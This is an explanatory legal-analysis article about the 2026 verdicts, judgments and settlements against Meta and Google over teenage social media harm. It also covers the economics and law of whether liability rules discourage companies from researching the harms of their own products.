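K.G.M., a 20-year-old whose first name is Kaley, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said that compulsive use had led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google blamed her childhood, including alleged abuse by her mother, and argued that nobody who treated her had diagnosed an addiction, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026).

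Jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Meta in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), and to the same seven about YouTube.

| Question, in short | What a yes establishes |
|---|---|
| 1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating the platform? | Carelessness, but not which feature was at fault |
| 2. Was that a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | The carelessness contributed to her injuries |
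| 3. Did the company know, or should it reasonably have known, that the platform was dangerous for minors? | Actual or constructive knowledge, but not which |
| 4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this? | The same |
| 5. Did it fail to warn adequately? | Whatever it told users was not enough |
| 6. Would a reasonable platform have warned them? | The failure to warn was careless |
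| 7. Was that failure a substantial factor in harming her? | The lack of a warning contributed too |

The jury's answer to question 3 doesn't establish that either company actually knew of the danger. A juror would have answered yes whether they believed that Meta's executives had read every study or that the executives had read none but should have. Daily Journal describes the jury as deciding whether the companies "knowingly engineered" features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, but none of the seven questions mentions a feature or requires actual knowledge. The answers also don't show whether the jurors objected to the recommendation algorithm, the notifications or something else.

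K.G.M.'s lawyers used internal documents to show that executives knew about and discussed addictive effects on children, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). The seven questions did not require proof that executives knew. Without the documents, the lawyers could have used outside research to argue that a careful company would have known about these effects.

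The verdict was close. Jurors split 10–2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9–3 on the damages and how to divide them, and California requires nine of twelve to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google.

### Malice, and whose malice counts

The jurors also had to decide whether to punish the companies. On a further *Verdict Form*, they found by "clear and convincing evidence" that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". This standard of proof is higher than the one used in the rest of the case, where K.G.M. only had to show that her claims were more likely true than not.

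In California, malice includes despicable conduct by someone who is aware of a probable danger to others and willfully disregards it. This is the closest the verdict comes to a finding of actual knowledge. But the jurors gave one answer to a question with three alternatives, including malice and fraud, so the verdict doesn't show which they found, and fraud involves a different kind of knowledge.

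California also limits whose malice can make a company liable for punitive damages. As a rule, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted with malice, oppression or fraud, or must have authorized or later approved such conduct by someone else. A managing agent is a person with substantial independent authority over decisions that set company policy, whatever their job title. A senior researcher who manages 50 people may not qualify, while an executive who decides what the feed maximizes across the whole product probably would.

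This rule makes it very hard to win punitive damages by adding up what different employees knew. In the example of the three teams, the company could well be negligent. But if nobody on those teams sets policy, their combined knowledge doesn't show that any executive consciously disregarded a danger.

Suppose the head of research sends the 8% figure to the chief product officer and proposes switching to Policy B, but the chief product officer refuses because the switch would reduce use by two minutes per day. The plaintiff can then point to one senior person who knew about the harm and decided to let it continue. A rejected fix is therefore much stronger evidence at this stage if an executive rejected it. Mark Zuckerberg's decision to keep cosmetic surgery filters is an obvious example, although a defense lawyer would point to his comment that he had seen no data showing harm.

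The jurors in K.G.M.'s case did not have to identify whose malice they had found. Zuckerberg testified for a day and insisted that Meta does not design its platforms to maximize the time users spend on them. Two jurors later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he had seemed to change parts of it. They may have blamed him personally, but their remarks outside the courtroom are not a jury finding.

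It is harder to guess whom the jurors had in mind at Google. K.G.M.'s lawyer reminded them of YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. That is good evidence that YouTube's managers wanted people to watch more, but not that they knew this would make some viewers ill.

### Why the punishment was so small

The jurors heard that Meta had about $217 billion in shareholders' equity and Google's parent about $415 billion. After about 40 more minutes of deliberation, they set punitive damages at $2.1 million for Meta, or roughly $1 for every $100,000 of its equity, and $900,000 for Google.

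The same two jurors said the panel reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn, then considering what K.G.M. had been through and what kind of job she could now hold. That method makes sense for compensation but has little to do with punishing or deterring a company, so the small punitive award is probably a poor measure of how badly the jurors thought Meta and Google had behaved. If other juries work this way, proof of malice may not add much to the cost of a single case, though thousands of similar cases are pending.

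Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the punitive damages stand when she upheld the verdict in June. According to a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), she found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". They quote a milder passage about Google, in which she said that YouTube put its own profits ahead of safety concerns. Most companies weigh profit against safety to some degree, so Google has an argument to make on appeal. Her finding that substantial evidence supports the verdict also doesn't mean she would have reached it herself.

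Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The appeals court could uphold the negligence finding and still strike out the punitive damages, because the two depend on different evidence about what the companies knew.

### New Mexico counted children

New Mexico sued Meta under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law that allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability in N.M. social media trial* that jurors found Meta liable on two counts, unfair or deceptive practices and unconscionable practices, and that the violations were willful on both.

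Internal research mattered more to this claim than to negligence, because New Mexico argued that Meta's assurances about teenagers' safety contradicted research it had kept secret. Jurors considered specific statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and the global head of safety, Antigone Davis, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Meta's lawyer told jurors that the state had to prove the company "intentionally lied", and that no witness or document had shown that it did.

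The state also had evidence from outside the company. Its investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations those accounts received. Jurors did not explain how much weight they gave to this evidence or to Meta's files, so the files may not account for the whole verdict.

The size of the penalty depended mostly on what counted as one violation. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would have stayed off it if they had been. The state wanted them to count every teenage user, about 208,700 people. At $5,000 on each of two counts, that would have come to nearly $2.1 billion. The jurors settled on 37,500 people, about 18% of the state's figure, and applied the maximum on both counts:

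37,500 people × 2 counts × $5,000 = $375 million

Juror Linda Payton said that the number of teenagers, 37,500, was a compromise, but that each child was worth the maximum. The number therefore does not measure how many children Meta misled, let alone how many it injured. The jurors had to estimate how many families would have acted on information they never received, which probably nobody could have done precisely.

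A penalty counted by person grows with the audience, which is appropriate when a company tells millions of people the same thing. In a separate case, another New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects such as data privacy and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. If penalties were counted by statement and capped at $5,000 each, the total for 26 lies would be at most $130,000.

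After the Santa Fe verdict, shares in Meta, then worth about $1.5 trillion, rose 5% in early after-hours trading. The company said it would appeal.

### What the New Mexico judge found Meta knew

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard a second phase of the same case without a jury. He ruled in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on August 6, that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. He found that schools, hospitals and the police were all dealing with the consequences.

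New Mexico recognizes two versions of this claim. The statutory version covers only people who create a nuisance "knowingly", while the older, judge-made version doesn't require knowledge. Biedscheid found both proven, and his decision is much more informative than either jury's verdict because he had to give reasons.

He relied heavily on Meta's research. By 2018, an internal report had described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". A June 2019 document reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual purposes. A 2020 presentation, drawing on nearly 80 of Meta's studies, described teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. In 2022, researchers reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. A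 2023 presentation stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

Biedscheid attributed the contents of the reports to Meta, much as ordinary imputation allows, and concluded that the company had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. He did not identify an executive who had read the reports and decided to carry on. A California judge could not have awarded punitive damages on that reasoning alone, so the same reports may support a nuisance order in one state but not punitive damages in another.

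The evidence that Meta caused the harm is more open to dispute. The state's expert Zachary Ward estimated from a 2023 survey that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He put this at 21% of the children with any such concern, which implies that nearly half of all children had one, so the definition must be broad. He adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time can't fully separate children whom social media made unhappy from unhappy children who use it more. Three of Meta's experts testified that the science doesn't definitively establish that social media causes these harms. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together.

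Ward's estimate also covered social media in general. Biedscheid accepted that other companies shared the blame and that American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, but held that this did not excuse Meta. He reduced the state's proposal to reflect Meta's market share, cut the period from 15 years to five, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The jury's penalty brings the total so far to $942 million, if both decisions survive on appeal.

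### Limits around the algorithm

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the Knight Institute's essay on recommendation algorithms, testified that Meta could include safety and well-being in what its system optimizes for, or ask users more often what they value. Biedscheid refused to order such changes. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He accepted Meta's comparison of itself to a factory that a court may order to stop polluting but not to close, and thought rewriting the algorithm would be like putting the factory into receivership.

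He also left autoplay and infinite scroll alone, partly because he had no power over Meta's competitors and teenagers could simply move to another app. But he ordered several changes for users under 18 in New Mexico, to last five years:

- Meta may not recommend their accounts to adults they aren't connected to.
- It must hide like counts by default, and only a parent or guardian can agree to turn them back on.
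- With some exceptions, it must stop push notifications from 10pm to 7am, and during school hours in term time.
- It must limit their use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month in total.

Biedscheid left the optimizer's objective unchanged and added constraints. The ban on recommending minors to adult strangers directly limits what the optimizer may choose, even though he wrote that he was granting no relief on the design of the algorithms. Compliance with the ban is also easy to check, unlike compliance with an instruction to give well-being more weight.

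The order on like counts goes further than the version of Project Daisy that Instagram recommended to its managers in 2020, because teenagers cannot reverse it themselves. The time limit is much looser. It allows 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users, and the system can still encourage more use up to that limit.

### Cases that ended before a verdict

Other companies paid without a jury deciding what they knew. Snap and TikTok each paid Breathitt County's schools $8 million, and YouTube paid slightly more than $2 million and provided training for teachers, in addition to Meta's $9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). The total exceeds the district's $25 million annual budget but is well below the $60 million or more it had requested, mainly for mental health programs.

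The district had estimated that its staff lost at most $3 million worth of time to social media, so the companies paid at least nine times that. They may have feared a large award for the mental health programs, or wanted to keep their documents and executives away from another jury two months after the March verdicts. The internal files clearly gave the district some bargaining power, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers had relied on them when she let the case go to trial. But a settlement is not an admission, and the amount doesn't show how much of it was due to the documents.

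The Breathitt settlement is also a poor guide to what the remaining cases are worth. More than 1,300 other districts have sued, and at $27 million each they would receive about $35 billion. But Breathitt is small, and the companies chose it as a test case. They may also have paid extra to avoid the first trial. The next trial, in a case brought by a district in Tucson, Arizona, is due in February 2027.

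In July, a 15-year-old from Florida dropped his case against Meta days before it was due to begin in Los Angeles. He had already settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap but received nothing from Meta, according to *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026). His lawyers said the litigation had been successful overall and that he was worried about a grueling, weeks-long trial. Meta can fairly call the withdrawal a win, but it doesn't show that his evidence was weak. A teenager who sues over his mental health has to answer questions from the company's lawyers about the worst parts of his life, as K.G.M. did.

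### Who pays when the harm was deliberate?

A company can also lose insurance coverage if it is proven to have known about the harm. Liability insurance generally covers accidents. California doesn't allow insurers to cover punitive damages for a company's own misconduct. It also bars coverage for losses that a policyholder causes willfully, which generally means more than recklessness. If executives read a study of their company's feed and knew that injuries were almost certain, the company may therefore have to pay the whole award itself, even though it might have been insured if it had carelessly failed to do the study.

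The jurors in Los Angeles based their finding of malice on the same conduct that made the companies liable. An insurer could therefore argue that it does not have to cover even the compensatory damages. The company would reply that conscious disregard of a risk is only recklessness, and that the jury did not find that anyone expected K.G.M. to be hurt.

An insurer may also have to pay for the company's lawyers, usually if the complaint includes any claim that the policy might cover. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to be careful about how they describe internal research. Alleging that every harmful feature was a deliberate choice strengthens their case for punitive damages but gives the insurer a reason to refuse to pay. A refusal matters little when the defendant is Meta, but a small app company's insurance policy may be the only thing worth collecting.

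## Does the law reward companies for not looking?

When a company studies its product and finds a harm, it creates evidence for plaintiffs and may put its insurance at risk. A company that never did the study can at least say it didn't know. Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1990s about whether liability law rewards companies for staying ignorant.

### The price of ignorance

Suppose a video company thinks there is a 0.3 chance that one of its features is harmful. If it is, users will lose $200 million. A study that settles the question costs $5 million, and a fix that removes the harm costs $40 million. A company that does the study, and fixes the feature if necessary, expects to spend 5 + 0.3 × 40 = $17 million. If it does nothing, its users can expect to lose 0.3 × 200 = $60 million. The study is worth doing, but a company that cares only about its own costs will do it only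 if it expects doing nothing to cost it more than $17 million.

If a company is liable only for harms it actually knew about, ignorance costs it nothing. If it is also liable for harms it should have known about, ignorance costs it 60. Most real cases fall in between, because people injured by something nobody has studied may struggle to prove their case. If they win with probability q, ignorance costs the company 60q on average, and the study is cheaper when q is above 17/60, or about 0.28.

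| What the company does | Only actual knowledge counts | It always pays if it should have known | Victims of an unstudied harm win 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study, no fix | **0** | 60 | **12** |
| Study, then fix if harmful | 17 | **17** | 17 |
| Study, then refuse to fix | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Fix without a study | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The third row assumes that victims always win once they can show a court the company's own study. On paper, no company should end up in that row, since the fix costs 40 and the damages are 200. But a manager may discount the damages heavily if the lost revenue would appear this quarter, while a lawsuit might take six years and the damages might come out of another department's budget. A manager who counts the damages at less than a fifth of their size will refuse the fix.

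A researcher who expects that refusal has a good reason not to propose the study. In the last column, the study would raise the company's cost from 12 to 65 and leave users no better off. This worry is realistic, because Meta's researchers had watched the company make hiding like counts an optional setting that hardly anyone used.

Fixes are also rarely complete. If this one removes only three-quarters of the harm, people who are still injured can use the study in court, and the expected cost of looking rises to 5 + 0.3 × (40 + 50) = 32. The company will then do the study only if q is above 0.53. So a company that would find a problem and fix most of it may still save money by not looking.

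### Can victims win without the company's research?

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, was more optimistic. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize his model as showing that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, will do the right amount of research because it bears the whole 60. Under negligence, the result depends on details of the rule, such as whether courts ask if the company should have investigated or only if it took enough care.

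In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that this reasoning leaves out the main problem, because Shavell assumed victims could get the information elsewhere and win. In the example, that means he set q at 1. But someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. Often only the manufacturer can do that research, so a manufacturer that does none can usually avoid liability.

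Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and pairs it with a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts protect a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art testing and still missed a danger. But the standard is vague and varies between states, and the plaintiff often chooses where to sue. If a jury decides the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses the defense and the plaintiff can use the bad test results against it.

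Wagner reports that in the 1980s, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. Scientists could make at least a partial assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which regulators make companies test, but of only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. These figures suggest that few companies test for slow-developing harms when nobody requires it. They don't show that companies avoided testing for fear of lawsuits, since testing is also expensive.

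Social media resembles Wagner's chemicals in that depression and anxiety are common and have many causes, which keeps q low. But academics can study Instagram's effects without Meta's help, though less well. Platforms also record what users do and run experiments on them already, so a study of harm adds little to their costs.

Wagner thought it would be surprising if manufacturers ever volunteered to research long-term hazards, but Meta ran dozens of such studies. It may have wanted to improve its products, or its managers may not have expected a jury to see the results. If the second explanation is right, the 2021 leaks should have changed how the company did research.

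Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can also make a company prefer not to know its own risk, even when the information is free. A company that doesn't know its risk pays an average premium, while one that finds out it is dangerous pays more. This probably matters more to a small app developer than to Meta, which can absorb large losses.

A duty to disclose can also discourage research. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) finds that companies learn more about their products' risks when they can keep bad results to themselves. Consumers gain when a company discloses what it already knows, but under a negligence rule the loss of research could outweigh that gain. The failure-to-warn claims against the platforms may also discourage research, though this matters less if the companies would have done the research anyway for commercial reasons.

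### Do jurors punish a company for weighing the risk?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. The company had compared the cost of changing the design with the cost of burn injuries, and the economist Kip Viscusi thinks the jury's award was partly a reaction to that analysis.

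In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested the idea on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a car accident. In some versions the company had analyzed the risk beforehand, and the type of analysis varied. Jurors were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had weighed risk against cost, even when its analysis was sound.

Some of the companies in the experiment also put a higher value on a human life, as government agencies do. Jurors made these companies pay more, even though a company that uses a higher figure should buy more safety. *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes this to anchoring, meaning that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for the award.

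In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the result unsurprising, given the outrage over Ford's decision not to spend eleven dollars per car to make the Pinto safer. Jurors may object to a company that knowingly accepts deaths to save small sums, whether or not its arithmetic is right. Many people would consider this objection a moral judgment, though an economist would call it an error.

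Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the amounts depended on how the trial presented the analysis. The jurors also could not or would not follow model instructions designed to produce efficient awards. In another Viscusi experiment, described in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges did better than jurors. Other scholars doubted that such experiments justified taking decisions away from juries. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticized related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie as a failed "social science case for change".

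These studies don't establish that doing research gets companies punished. The companies in the 2000 experiment had analyzed a safety improvement and decided against it, which puts them in the third row of the table, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors treat a company that finds a danger and fixes it. The participants also answered individually after reading a summary, while real jurors deliberate after weeks of evidence. In Los Angeles, the jurors in K.G.M.'s case saw a great deal of internal research and set punitive damages at only $3 million.

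### What changed at Meta after the leaks

In October 2021, shortly after Frances Haugen's documents became public, Facebook restricted access to some internal safety discussion groups that had been open to most staff. That month Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, denied that the company commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet".

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, disputed that in September 2025, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality products. They said that after the leaks, Meta's lawyers screened research on young users' safety and sometimes blocked it. According to Sattizahn, a teenager in Germany told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality, and a manager then had the recording and the notes deleted.

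Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety. It also said privacy rules required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules may well explain why Meta deleted the recording, though it could presumably have kept an anonymous note of the allegation. The number of approved studies shows that research continued, but it doesn't show what the lawyers removed from that research.

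Meta kept doing research. It surveyed clinicians in 2022 and started Project Myst in 2023. But lawyers appear to have become more involved in deciding what researchers studied and wrote down.

It is too early to say whether the March 2026 verdicts have led companies to cut research. Any cuts would also be hard to see from outside, because companies don't disclose which studies they decided not to run.

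### "Remove", "block" and "limit"

The most direct evidence of the lawyers' role comes from four documents that Meta gave to the District of Columbia and then tried to take back. The District is suing Meta for consumer deception. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal litigation had begun. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court describes them in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two, researchers pass on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove material showing that the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third concerns the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. In the fourth, researchers discuss legal advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

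Attorney-client privilege normally keeps legal advice secret. Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses that protection if it uses the advice to commit a crime or fraud, or in some courts other serious misconduct. Judge Williams applied the exception because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, though she noted in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta told Engadget that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (*Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). In January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it described the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

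Two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents that month. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal court's reasoning. Most of the messages concerned the Project Myst study. Meta had already handed over seven versions of the study and confirmed that it still had drafts from before the lawyers' advice. The court ordered Meta to produce those drafts too, so that plaintiffs could see what had changed. Since nobody had destroyed any evidence, the lawyers' messages stayed privileged. The court left open whether they would remain so if the drafts turned out not to exist.

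The California state court went further, holding that legal advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs can tell a jury that a company changed or dropped a study, but they can't see any legal advice behind the decision.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes that ruling to argue against Williams's decision. The business groups argue that almost any advice on avoiding liability could count as "obfuscation". For example, lawyers routinely ask staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion, and companies need to get that advice in confidence.

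They have a point that Williams's wording is broad. But correcting a careless sentence is very different from removing a finding because an investigator might read it. The California approach handles edits well because the earlier draft survives. It does much less about a study that lawyers stop before it begins, since there are no drafts to compare. A company that wants to avoid learning of a harm could therefore cancel the research, keep the reason secret, and be safer than if it had edited the results.

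Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that would have overturned Williams's decision before the end of the case. Mealey's *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (2026) reports that the appeals court saw no "adequate basis" for one. Her order therefore stands in Washington, without a full ruling on whether she was right. The federal court has kept to its own approach. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a slide deck, but not an employee's messages with the lawyers who wanted the deck changed.

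Claiming too much privilege also helps a company, at least for a while. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* that, months after the deadline for gathering evidence, Meta released 73,841 documents it had listed as privileged. The plaintiffs said they would seek sanctions. Privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the facts in them, so sending a research report to the legal department doesn't make its findings secret.

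### When avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge

The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had copied a French competitor's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court treated the company as knowing about the patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

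An executive who is fairly sure that a feature harms teenagers and cancels a study to avoid confirming it meets both conditions. The company in the worked example thinks there is a 30% chance of harm, which is hardly a high probability, so it can decline to look without being wilfully blind. The doctrine also doesn't cover a researcher who never proposes the study. Project Mercury, the experiment that Meta stopped after the pilot, is a harder case. If Meta sincerely thought the method was flawed, as it says, the pilot may not have convinced anyone that harm was probable.

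The duty to test covers more of these situations, because it applies even to a company with no suspicions. Since at least the *Borel* asbestos case, courts have expected manufacturers to know what an expert would know. Wagner cites a California decision that required follow-up studies after customers complained of toxic shock syndrome from tampons. A platform that receives thousands of complaints from parents could face a similar argument.

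The weakness is that a plaintiff who proves that the company should have tested still has to prove that the product injured her, and the missing test might have been her best evidence. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring a company that failed to do basic tests to disprove causation, which would raise q. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), argues that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. It builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's proposed "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a defendant pay for the missing research.

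### Fixing the product after someone is hurt

American evidence law is also designed not to punish companies for making repairs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes its product safer after an injury, the plaintiff can't use the change to prove that the company was negligent, that the product was defective or that it needed a warning. She can still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

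This gives a company some reason to adopt a fix, because the rule doesn't cover a fix that the company tested and rejected. But federal courts generally apply the rule to the repair and not to the investigation that led to it. A company that studies an injury and then changes its feed may keep evidence of the change out of the trial while the study is admitted. The rule also helps only in suits by people injured before the change. California, where many of the social media cases are pending, doesn't apply its own version of the rule to strict liability claims.

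### Should the law keep self-critical research secret?

Some lawyers want courts to go further and recognize a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would let a company study its own failings without having to give the results to plaintiffs. In 1970 a federal court in Washington protected a hospital's internal reviews of patient care on roughly this reasoning. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have a strong reason to do them, to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

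In the worked example, such a shield would not affect whether the company does the research if the fix is complete, because nobody would be left to sue over the harm. If the fix removes only three-quarters of the harm, people injured by the rest could no longer use the study, so they would win with probability q instead of always winning. The company would then do the research when q is above 0.38, instead of only when it is above 0.53. For values of q between those two figures, the shield would lead to more research and a safer product.

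The shield also weakens the pressure to act on a finding. Suppose a company has already done the study for commercial reasons and q is 0.2. Without the shield, it expects to pay 200 if it refuses the fix and 90 if it adopts it (40 for the fix and 50 in damages), so it adopts the fix. With the shield, refusing costs 200 × 0.2 = 40 and adopting costs 40 + 50 × 0.2 = 50. The company saves money by leaving the feature alone, and the public never learns what it found.

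Meta did much of its research without any such protection, so a full shield would probably have hidden more harm than it uncovered. The case for a full shield is stronger for companies that currently do no research. A narrower shield could protect a study only if the company discloses the result to a regulator and fixes the problem within a set time. A company that refused to fix the problem would get no protection.

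## Which rules make a company act on what it finds?

A company is liable for injuries only after somebody has been hurt. Other rules apply earlier and can require a company to look for harm, report what it finds, change the system, or explain why it won't. Few rules require all four, so a company running Policy A could survey its users every year, send the 8% figure to a regulator, and still leave the ranking score unchanged.

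### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states comes closest to requiring all four. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the company to trial in Oakland on August 18. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice, the states argued that Meta designed Instagram's features to addict children, documented the resulting harm internally and failed to warn parents.

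Arturo Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged in public (Ruwitch 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). The states also questioned Adam Mosseri about "Take a Break", which they accused him of promoting although few teenagers used the feature. He was due back on the stand the next morning, but Meta settled first. On August 26, Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the deal as a consent judgment, which courts can enforce like any other order.

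Meta will pay most of the money in ten yearly installments. PPC Land (2026) added up the schedules attached to the agreement:

| Payment | Total |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed installments | $11.66 billion |
| Installments that depend on Meta's competitors | $5.02 billion |
| States' legal costs, and older complaints about Facebook users' data | $0.53 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

Meta's own figure is about $18 billion. The difference seems to be a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Searchlight New Mexico reports that New Mexico and Florida stayed out. Meta took in $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so each guaranteed installment equals less than two days of ad revenue.

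The main changes apply to users under 18 in the participating states:

- They get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
- They can't use the apps between midnight and 6am, except for messaging and settings. Meta must also hold back most push notifications from 10pm to 7am and during school hours.
- Meta must interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break.
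- Meta must hide like counts, and may not offer filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Meta must offer it every 90 days, unless they turn the reminders off, and may not steer them toward either answer.

Only a parent can loosen the time limit or show the like counts again. Meta had already considered and rejected two of these changes, hiding like counts by default and banning cosmetic surgery filters.

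The default time limit and the night block closely resemble design claims that Gonzalez Rogers had barred the school districts from bringing. Meta could still agree to both measures, because a company can give up a defense when it settles. So the states probably got more by negotiating than they could have won at trial.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the deal weaker than what his state had won, according to Fortune (2026). That is doubtful for the time limit, since the deal allows two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, and the New Mexico order allows 90. However, a parent can raise the deal's two-hour limit.

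### What the settlement leaves to the optimizer

The settlement's terms constrain the system but don't require Meta to stop ranking posts by predicted engagement. For two hours a day, the feed can be as hard to put down as before, and Meta has a reason to get as much engagement as it can in that time. Teenagers can avoid this ranking by choosing the chronological feed, though probably few will, even with the regular prompts.

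An optimizer will also push use toward whatever the limit doesn't cover, here messages and long videos. The agreement addresses this by barring Meta from suggesting that teenagers who reach the limit open their messages, watch a long video or switch to another Meta app. Meta must also try to detect when one person has several accounts and count the time spent on all of them together. Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but worried about "backdoors" around the parental controls.

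Teenagers can move to a competitor, so part of the settlement depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube. If all three accept equivalent obligations, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app, still with a maximum of two hours in total, and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. Meta pays the $5 billion in conditional installments only if the richest competitors also make matching payments. Meta would therefore pay more if its rivals joined, yet in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) it publicly urged two of them to do so. This makes commercial sense because the extra $502 million a year is less than a day of Meta's advertising revenue, and Meta would no longer lose teenagers to apps without limits.

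### Looking, reporting and explaining

Less publicized clauses in Sections II.E.3 and II.F.3 require Meta to do regular internal research, measure how often teenagers are exposed to harm, take steps to reduce that exposure, and make changes where its policies miss harm. This removes much of the advantage of not looking for harm, because Meta can no longer avoid creating evidence about teenagers by canceling all its studies.

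Meta's prevalence figures count only posts that break its rules, so they can't show that the rules are too narrow. Surveying users, as Béjar did, seems a better way to meet the requirement to look for what the policies miss.

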